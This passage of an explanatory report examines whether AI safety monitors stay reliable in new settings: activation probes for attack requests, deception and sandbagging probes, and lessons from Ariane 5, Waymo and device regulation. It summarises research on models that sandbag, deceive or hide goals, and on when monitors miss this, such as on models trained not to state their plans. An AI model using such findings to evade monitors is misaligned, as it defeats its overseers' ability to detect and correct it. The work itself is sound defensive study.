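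Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the panel's equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority verdict rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only the three frontier judges from different companies was more accurate, at 93.3%. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did better than those three, scoring 71.3% to their 68.0%.

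## Probes that met longer inputs in production

Having a second language model check every prompt can almost double the cost of running the first. An activation probe costs far less. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published in January 2026, describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini. Prompts can be about a million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and training on prompts of that length is expensive, so the researchers trained mostly on short ones. A standard probe trained this way missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

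### How a probe turns a prompt into one score

For each token, every layer of Gemini computes a list of numbers. The probes use the list from one layer, about halfway through the model. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for the token. It then averages the token scores over the whole prompt:

score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n

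Here xⱼ is the list of numbers for token *j*, w is the list of weights, and *n* is the number of tokens. The probe converts the average into a probability and flags the prompt if the probability is above a threshold.

Suppose the probe flags any prompt whose tokens have an average score above 0. Each of the ten tokens in a dangerous request scores 10, and every other token scores −0.5. In a 100-token prompt containing the request, the scores add up to 100 − 45 = 55, so the average is 0.55 and the probe flags the prompt. In a 10,000-token prompt containing the same request, the scores add up to 100 − 4,995 = −4,895, so the average is −0.49 and the probe misses the attack. A prompt with no dangerous tokens would average −0.50. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the averages of harmless prompts would differ from one another by much more than 0.01.

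An attention probe also averages the tokens' scores, but it learns to weight some tokens more than others. If each dangerous token had 50 times the weight of an ordinary one, the ten dangerous tokens would carry 85% of the weight in the short prompt, and the average would be 8.4. In the prompt of 10,000 tokens, they would carry only 5%, and the average would be about 0. The harmless long prompts in DeepMind's tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and at that length the ten tokens would carry less than 0.1%.

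### Taking the maximum

The highest token score does not depend on how much harmless text surrounds that token. In the example, it is 10 in both prompts. DeepMind's MultiMax probe has several sets of weights, called heads, and adds together the highest token score from each.

The drawback is that every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a 100-token prompt would set off a false alarm about 0.01% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time.

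The probe that DeepMind selected for further experiments is a compromise. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, calculates an attention-weighted average within each window, and uses the highest average. This usually reduces the effect of a single odd token, while a short dangerous passage still stands out.

### Trained on short prompts, tested on long ones

The researchers trained the probes on about 3,200 examples. All were short prompts or multi-turn conversations, and only 41 were multi-turn attacks. They trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points, then used separate validation data to choose the best run and set its threshold. The validation data contained only short attacks and ordinary short prompts unrelated to coding.

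Every test set differed from the training and validation data, and no prompt appeared in more than one of the three. The ordinary short prompts in the test were all about coding and came from a different Google product than those used in training. To make long prompts, the researchers added code from related public repositories to requests. They placed each attack before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. Adding code does not change whether a request is an attack, so this is a covariate shift, which may change sensitivity and specificity.

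The threshold minimised a weighted average of the error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions, such as how a past breach happened. Weighting ordinary false alarms so heavily makes sense when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, and a probe caught 91% of attacks and flagged 0.7% of harmless prompts, only about 12% of its alerts would be real attacks. If it caught the same share of attacks but flagged only 0.1% of harmless prompts, nearly half would be.

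The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each system flagged and the share of attacks that it missed, in percent.

| Probe or model | Ordinary short, flagged | Ordinary long, flagged | Security questions, flagged | Short attacks, missed | Long attacks, missed | Multi-turn attacks, missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.05 | 0.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 6.18 |
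| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.35 |
| Ten-token window (selected) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve design | 0.1 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 2.53 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.3 | 0.7 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 2.04 |

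Judging by the published percentages, the linear probe missed 229 of 231 long attacks, and the window probe missed seven. The difference was much smaller on short attacks, where the linear probe missed 13.7% and the window probe missed 8.6%. According to the paper's text, attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts, but its results table shows that they raised none and missed 88% of attacks.

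MultiMax caught almost every long attack but flagged 8% of ordinary long prompts. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of those ordinary prompts. An earlier fix, which takes the maximum of a moving average, missed only 2% of long attacks but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

AlphaEvolve is a DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently arrived at taking maximums. It scored the designs partly on long prompts, so its result is weaker evidence that a design developed on short prompts works on long ones. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the length problem, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

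The paper also says that one variant of the window probe outperformed all the language models, but in its results table Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have a lower overall error than any probe. The overall figures, which also cover two sets of deliberately disguised attacks, match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, although the paper gives the weight as 5. With a weight of 5, the errors would be about 3.1% for Flash, 4.2% for the selected probe and 12.3% for the linear probe. The selected probe is still good value, since running it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running Flash.

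Anyone who tested the probes without a change of setting would have chosen the wrong design. On public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source, the attention probe had the highest median AUROC (0.983), slightly ahead of the window probe (0.979). The validation data also helped little in choosing a training run. For the median design, choosing the run that did best on validation data out of 100 lowered overall test error by only 0.3 percentage points, and another run would often have done much better on the test.

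### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A cascade handles easy cases with an overseer that takes little compute and the rest with one that takes more. DeepMind's version sets two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and Gemini classifies the prompts in between.

The researchers searched for the best thresholds by starting with Gemini deciding every prompt. They then handed prompts over to the probe from both ends of the score range, each time choosing the end where saving a call to Gemini added the least error. Sometimes the error fell, because the probe was right about prompts that Gemini got wrong. The best cascade therefore had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in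 another.

The gain in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars are wide and overlap. The researchers also compared thresholds on the test data, which may make the best cascade look slightly better than it is. The saving is much more certain, since the probe costs almost nothing and the total cost depends mainly on how many prompts go to Flash.

A cascade cannot help if the probe gives attacks and harmless prompts almost the same score. In the earlier example, the long attack averaged −0.49 and harmless text −0.50, so any band wide enough to include the attack would send nearly every long prompt to Flash. The thresholds may also need resetting in a new setting, as Epic's sepsis thresholds did at different hospitals. A drift in scores can raise costs by moving more prompts into the band, or keep difficult cases from reaching Flash by moving them out of it.

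### What the new designs left unsolved

The selected probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts harmlessly and becomes malicious over several messages. Flash missed about half as many. A ten-token window is better suited to detecting a single dangerous request than an intention that emerges gradually. The 41 training examples may also have been too few for the probe to learn the pattern.

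No design was best on every kind of input. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared using the last token, a plain average and an attention-weighted average to detect three behaviours, and similarly found that the best choice depended on the behaviour and the data. DeepMind's probes check only users' requests, not Gemini's replies, and their error rates come from test sets, not live traffic.

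### What probes learn to recognise

Averaging can make a probe lose a signal in a long prompt. A probe can also fail because it has learned the wrong signal, as the hip-fracture model did when it relied on the scanner.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but they flagged only between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar harmful sets. A different threshold would probably not have fixed this. One probe for Gemma 3 27B flagged 17% and 22% of the prompts in the two harmful sets, but also 21% of the prompts in an unfamiliar harmless set.

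They then ran a series of tests to find out what the probes had learned:

- A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the original datasets. The probes could therefore have done well there without detecting harmfulness.
- The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt and keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts.
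- When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of them, so much of the problem lay in the phrasing.
- The probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

The training data probably encouraged this. When all the harmful examples come from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, any difference in style between the two predicts the label. DeepMind's training data included harmless security questions, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the topic alone. *False Sense of Security* also used only the last token's activations, so its error rates may not apply to other probe designs.

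*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect. When the researchers removed the most predictive words, the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. Random scoring would give an AUROC of about 0.5, so these probes usually ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones.

A probe can also depend on text that states the behaviour outright. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes for three behaviours: sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Filtering out text that gave the behaviour away, such as an instruction to underperform, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 before the filtering, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74.

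A probe that relies on such text to recognise a plan to underperform is still useful wherever models state their plans, and it uses less compute than having a language model read them. But its test results are weak evidence of how well it would work on models that don't state their plans.

Deception probes have some of the best records on clean data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on instructions to be honest or deceptive and on simple role-playing scenarios. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) notes that AUROCs above 0.96 have been reported for probes of this kind on clean benchmarks. Its own probes, on Gemma 3 models, had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the writing style changed. Training on a variety of styles raised the average AUROC to about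 0.98 on styles the probes had not seen. Evidently, the activations still contained information about deception, but the original training data had been too uniform for the probes to learn to detect it across styles.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* offers a possible mechanism. The features that a probe weights most heavily seem to reflect superficial properties of its training data, while other features represent the distinction more abstractly. Using a language model to select the abstract features closed 78% of the gap to the best possible selection on an insider trading test, but only 25% on a sandbagging test.

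A successful transfer can also be misleading if the two settings share a format. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) detected lies about each of the other two with a perfect AUROC of 1.000. *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have recognised the template used for the lies, which was the same in every subject.

### Probes that did carry over

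In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes mainly on short dialogues, and the probes still worked on coding agents. They assembled about 163,000 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model had said something it knew to be false. Most were simple conversations with a follow-up question, such as whether the answer had been accurate. The agents in the test had an ordinary task and, in some runs, also a hidden one that the user had not requested.

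After each of the agent's steps, the researchers added a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They ran the probe once with the answer "No" filled in and once with "Yes", and used the difference between the two scores. The probe read only the tokens of this short exchange. The model had already brought information from the rest of the transcript into those tokens, so the probe did not have to average over the whole transcript.

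On the benchmarks SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The strongest language models that read the agents' actions had 0.977 and 0.976. The comparison leaves out some leading commercial models, which refused too many requests to be useful as monitors. The probes performed much worse on the smallest models, but their performance kept improving with more training data, up to the full set.

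Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether the probes needed textual evidence. They trained models to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, then measured how well the probes separated false denials from true ones. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, so the probes used more than the visible text for those five. For another model it was only 0.63. Asking the model directly and comparing the probabilities of its two possible answers worked about as well overall.

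Varied training data did not help in a similar experiment. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) retrained language models to say whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, even when training combined several kinds. Transfer depended more on surface similarity than on the category of lie.

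Several differences between the two studies could explain the contrast. Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the language model, used about 5,000 examples for each training set, and had labels so uncertain that a second check changed about a quarter of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not adjust the model, had about 30 times as many examples, and estimated that fewer than 1% of their labels were wrong. Neither study shows which difference mattered. *One Probe Won’t Catch Them All* favours a third approach, a separate probe for each type of deception, which improved accuracy by an average of 20% across ten scenarios.

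Probes have also done well under some smaller changes of input. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe for detecting a model's mistakes outperformed the model's own confidence on all six models tested, whether the researchers changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering information. When they made two changes at once, the probe outperformed confidence on five of the six. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that represent each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples. When moved from one set of maths problems to another, these probes had an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.630 for standard probes, but they did not beat standard probes on every task.

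The success with coding agents is evidence that the probes rank bad steps above harmless ones, more than that a threshold set in advance would work. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how many bad steps the probes caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, and they set each threshold using the harmless steps in the test data. They also chose a more specific question for BashArena, because the general one caused false alarms in its long runs. A company could set a similar threshold without labels by flagging the top 1% of all scores, since nearly all of its agents' steps are harmless. But the company still wouldn't know how many bad steps the probe missed. Even a 1% false-alarm rate per step is high for a long task. If the errors were independent, about 40% of harmless 50-step runs would set off at least one alarm.

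## Long failure-free records: Ariane 5 and driverless cars

A company may have no test results for its overseer on a new kind of work, but it may have two years of use in which nothing seemed to go wrong. Such a record has one advantage over a test, which is that its cases came from real work, so nobody had to guess what real work looks like. But nobody knows the right answers to most of the cases, and a failure enters the record only if someone notices it. Engineers have relied on records like this for decades, and doing so has sometimes led to expensive failures.

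### Guidance software from Ariane 4

On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence of its first launch, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the guidance unit, which measured the rocket's movements. The unit's design and software were practically the same as on Ariane 4, an earlier rocket that was still flying successfully.

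Part of the software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

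The alignment software calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an error in operations like this. They protected only four, to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the velocity number on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large for the 16-bit format.

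The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that the hardware had failed and a backup could take over. The backup ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

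More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem, because that rocket's trajectory kept the number safely below the limit. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that a ground test feeding the unit simulated signals from Ariane 5's trajectory would have exposed the fault, and simulations after the accident reproduced it. But the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it.

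The project team had planned to include real guidance units in its simulations of the whole flight. In 1992 it decided to use simulated units instead, partly because it considered the real ones already fully qualified. The board accepted the technical arguments for this decision but saw a definite risk in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. The board also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its operating limits, which would have shown that Ariane 5's trajectory lay outside them. The fixes listed in the European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996) included switching off the alignment software after lift-off and running real trajectories on the unit's electronics.

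### The rule of three

If the new cases are like the old ones, a clean record puts a numerical limit on the failure rate. Suppose a system fails on each case with probability *p*, and the cases are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%, since any higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely:

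(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 decisions without a failure, the upper bound on an overseer's failure rate is 0.1%. One failure in n decisions raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the overseer would then need about 4,700 decisions to reach the same 0.1% bound.

The bound applies only to the mix of cases in the record. Suppose 2,970 of the 3,000 decisions were about file edits and only 30 were about database commands, but database commands make up half the cases in the target setting. The bound is about 0.1% for file edits but 3/30, or 10%, for database commands. Half of 10% is 5%, and the file edits add almost nothing, so the bound in the target setting is about 5%. Even though the overseer has made no known mistakes, this is 50 times the original figure.

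Even this calculation assumes covariate shift, meaning that only the mix of cases has changed. If the record contained no database commands, the overseer could fail on every one, and the bound would be about 50%. Similarly, the Ariane 4 record contained no flights with a trajectory like Ariane 5's.

### What testing can prove about very rare failures

The rule of three also shows how much evidence a very strong claim needs. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Supporting that claim at 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 342 years, if every copy ran the same software under realistic conditions.

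That requirement prompted an earlier paper by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, which examined whether other evidence could fill the gap. They considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as developers fix faults, as well as models that calculate a system's reliability from its parts and informal arguments from good engineering practice. They found that combining these kinds of evidence could support stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims as strong as 10⁻⁹. They concluded that no method then existed for validating such reliability in systems that depend on complex software. About three months before the Ariane 5 launch, Strigini and Fenton (1996) told an ESA workshop, in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, that it was still impossible to soundly demonstrate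 very high dependability before software went into operation.

A simple Bayesian calculation leads to a similarly modest conclusion. Suppose a system has a constant failure rate, and an assessor treats every possible rate as equally plausible beforehand. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *s* hours without one is

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Anyone who wants to be confident that it will keep working for a long time needs a much longer record, or good reasons to trust the system that do not come from the record.

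Most AI overseers face less extreme requirements. To show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of bad actions, a company needs a record of 300 bad actions, all of them caught, under the rule of three. Collecting that many is feasible in a test but may take a long time in ordinary use.

### Proven in use

Some safety standards let engineers count past use as evidence. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, calls this "proven in use". It requires the component to have a clearly specified function and the record to belong to a particular version. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or close enough, and engineers must analyse any differences. Past operation counts only if people detected and reported the failures that occurred.

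Ariane's guidance unit would have failed the condition about similar use. An AI overseer could fail the one about versions, because a provider may update the underlying model every few months. The condition about detecting failures is the hardest for an overseer to meet, because a missed problem may leave no trace.

For safety functions that rarely have to act, the standard measures reliability as the chance of failure on demand, where a demand is any occasion when the function is needed. Its strictest level requires a chance below 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 30,000 demands without a failure. A monitor faces a demand only when an action is bad. If it has processed three million actions and ten were bad, only those ten count towards estimating its miss rate. Even if it caught all ten, the exact 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 26%.

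### Conservative Bayesian inference

"Close enough" doesn't specify how much weight to give a record from a similar but not identical setting. Bayesian methods can combine such a record with new evidence, but they normally require a complete prior, which states how plausible every possible failure rate was before the new evidence arrived. Few assessors could justify such a prior in detail.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a limited belief, such as a probability *θ* that the failure rate in the target setting is at most *ε*. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief leads to the least favourable conclusion. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) applies this approach to the probability that software will run without failure in the future.

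Suppose the assessor wants to know how confident to be that the failure rate is at most *b*, a looser limit than *ε*, after *n* clean cases in the target setting. The worst prior puts all of *θ* at exactly *ε* and the rest just above *b*. For independent cases, this gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

The record from the source setting affects the result only through *θ*. The table shows how many clean cases a company would need from the target setting to be 95% confident that an overseer fails on at most 0.1% of cases there.

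| Initial confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.01% | Clean target cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 5,710 |
| 50% | about 3,270 |
| 90% | about 830 |

A company that starts 90% confident needs only about a quarter as many cases as one that starts at 50%. But it cannot justify that 90% from the source record alone, because the figure also depends on how similar the two settings are. If the Ariane engineers had used this method, they might well have started with a high *θ*, and the formula would not have revealed that it was wrong.

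All these calculations treat the cases as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic, and derived bounds that allow for doubt about independence. An overseer's cases could easily be related. If a company's agents run the same scripts every night, thousands of decisions may be near-copies of a few.

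A longer failure-free record can justify less confidence in an overseer. Suppose an assessor thinks an overseer's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The assessor also sees a 5% chance that the cases are so alike that the overseer will get all of them right or all of them wrong. After 3,000 clean cases, the assessor should be 94% confident that the failure rate is 0.01%. After 30,000 clean cases, that confidence should fall to 66%.

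It falls because even the better overseer would have only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 independent cases without a failure. A clean record that long is a reason to suspect that the cases were near copies of each other, which would make them little more informative than a single case. If the overseer had failed on one of the 30,000, the cases could not all have been copies, and the assessor could be almost certain that this was the better overseer.

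Salako and Zhao (2022) report effects of this kind in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, with examples from nuclear power and driverless cars. If an assessor doesn't start with enough confidence in a system, favourable test results will eventually reduce that confidence. In some of their scenarios, a failure-free record supports less confidence than a record with a few failures.

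### Waymo's record in newer cities

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has one of the longest records of any AI system that makes safety-critical decisions. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or roughly 180 instead of 1,020. The record is far from failure-free. Human drivers have injury crashes often enough for a few hundred million miles to give a clear comparison, but Waymo considers its mileage still too low to compare fatal crashes.

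The results by area show whether the record carried over to Austin and Atlanta, which have far fewer miles than the three older markets.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
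| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

On this measure it did. Atlanta's figure rests on only about seven crashes, but even the upper end of its 95% interval, about 1.7 crashes per million miles, is roughly a quarter of the human rate. Waymo's crash rate also varied less between cities than its advantage over human drivers did. The highest Waymo rate in the table is 1.7 times the lowest, while the human rates differ by a factor of 3.4. Applying Phoenix's 71% reduction to San Francisco's human rate would have predicted 1.9 crashes per million miles, almost three times Waymo's actual rate there.

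An outside study was less clear about new cities. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysis of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, which counted crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had begun limited operation in 2024. The whole study included just 64 driverless crashes, and Austin's share was small, so the 4% is weak evidence of a problem. With so little data from Austin, someone deciding then whether to trust the cars there would have had to rely mainly on results from elsewhere.

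Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, raised a different objection in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, he said, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Waymo acknowledges that it pools miles from different software releases, because separating them would leave too few miles for each. It relies on a separate safety assessment to approve each release, and uses the crash record to check whether that process works. The record is then evidence about how Waymo develops and approves software, much as the results for Epic's second sepsis model were evidence about local tuning more than about any finished model.

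### Freeways and construction zones

Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles. It began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025 and recalled almost 4,000 cars seven months later. According to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), the cars' software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, and cars had driven into closed areas in San Francisco and Phoenix.

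Waymo paused its freeway rides and brought them back gradually from late July, Sataua reports. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Separately, in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state cited the cars' repeated entry into construction zones despite corrective action.

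None of this contradicts the 82% figure, which did not cover freeways. Waymo also says the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so a count of crashes would not have included them on any road. The figure supports trusting the cars on surface streets like those they have already driven. Waymo needed separate evidence for freeway construction zones, and the little that existed was unfavourable.

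### Failures that nobody sees

Waymo's illegal passes of school buses show how much a safety record depends on who checks it. In December 2025 the company filed a recall with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, because its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). By late January the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes, and it told Education Week (2026) that the passes had continued after the recall. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says the filing reported no collisions. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents reported to it had happened after Waymo installed the new software.

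Austin could count these violations because it had put cameras on all 519 of its school buses in 2024, School Transportation News reports. A city without such cameras might have had as many violations and known of very few. Waymo's crash statistics for Austin look excellent, but they would be the same with or without the cameras.

A crash is hard to overlook. It leaves damage, often involves other people, and Waymo has to report it to the regulator. When an AI overseer passes a bad action, often nothing visible happens. The leaked file still exists, the flawed program still runs, and the customer may never learn that the answer was wrong. What enters the record is only

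reported misses = bad cases × miss rate × share of misses that someone notices.

Suppose two monitors each handle a million actions, of which 1,000 are bad. The first misses 100 of them, and users notice 10% of those misses. The second misses 500, and users notice 2%. Both have ten reported misses, although the second misses five times as many. Moving a monitor to a company with less attentive users could make its record look better.

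Reviewing alarms cannot reveal these misses, so someone has to check a random sample of the cases the overseer passed. Multiplying the share of bad cases in that sample by the number of cases passed estimates the total missed, which can be compared with the number caught.

A sample with no bad actions can still show little about how well a monitor works. If a company checks 3,000 passed actions and finds nothing wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on the share of passed actions that are bad. But if only 0.1% of all actions are bad, a monitor that caught nothing would also stay within that limit. Audits of rare problems need larger or better-targeted samples.

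The people or systems checking the sample should also be likely to notice what the overseer missed. Austin's cameras were useful partly because they did not rely on Waymo's software to recognise a violation. A second language model that shares the overseer's blind spots would approve many of the same bad cases.

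## What a portable certificate would have to contain

A portable certificate is a statement of tested reliability meant to justify using a system in settings other than the one tested. Medical device approval is similar, because it lets the maker sell the device to hospitals that took no part in the tests. The European Union's AI Act will impose comparable requirements for AI systems in sensitive uses. Both sets of rules cover changes to a system more fully than changes to the setting where it is used.

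### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device for an intended use, such as detecting a particular disease in adults. It has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most makers had to show that their device was substantially equivalent, in intended use, technology and test results, to one already on the market. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards.

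Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said in April 2026 that developers should validate an AI device in its intended use population (MedTech Dive, 2026). But one such population can include very different hospitals. It could include all nine hospitals where the accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model varied so much.

A maker that changes an authorised device generally needs a new submission. It can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the method for developing and validating them, and their likely effects. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that a plan can cover adaptations to a single site if they stay within the intended use. Such a plan would suit a sepsis model that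 each hospital retrains on its own patients' data, because the FDA would review the retraining procedure and its tests.

The plan covers only changes to the device, so it does not apply when a hospital's patients or record-keeping change while the software stays the same. Someone has to notice the effect. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), FDA acknowledges that makers test many AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". FDA asks what should trigger a reassessment but proposes no rule.

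The FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime in January 2025. Finalising it is a top priority for the agency's 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). In August, the FDA (2026) again asked for views on monitoring after sale, in a discussion paper on generative AI devices. On 3 December, ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. In November, ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop a method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

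### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act. The National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. The duties probably wouldn't apply to a monitor for a company's coding agents unless it was part of a high-risk system.

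The Act's counterpart to intended use is the intended purpose, which includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider describes. Under *Recital 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the required accuracy depends on that purpose, and a system should perform consistently throughout its life. *Article 15* (European Commission) requires the provider's instructions to state the level of accuracy and the measures used, but it sets no minimum figure and does not require results from each site. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect the Act's legal terms to machine-learning research.

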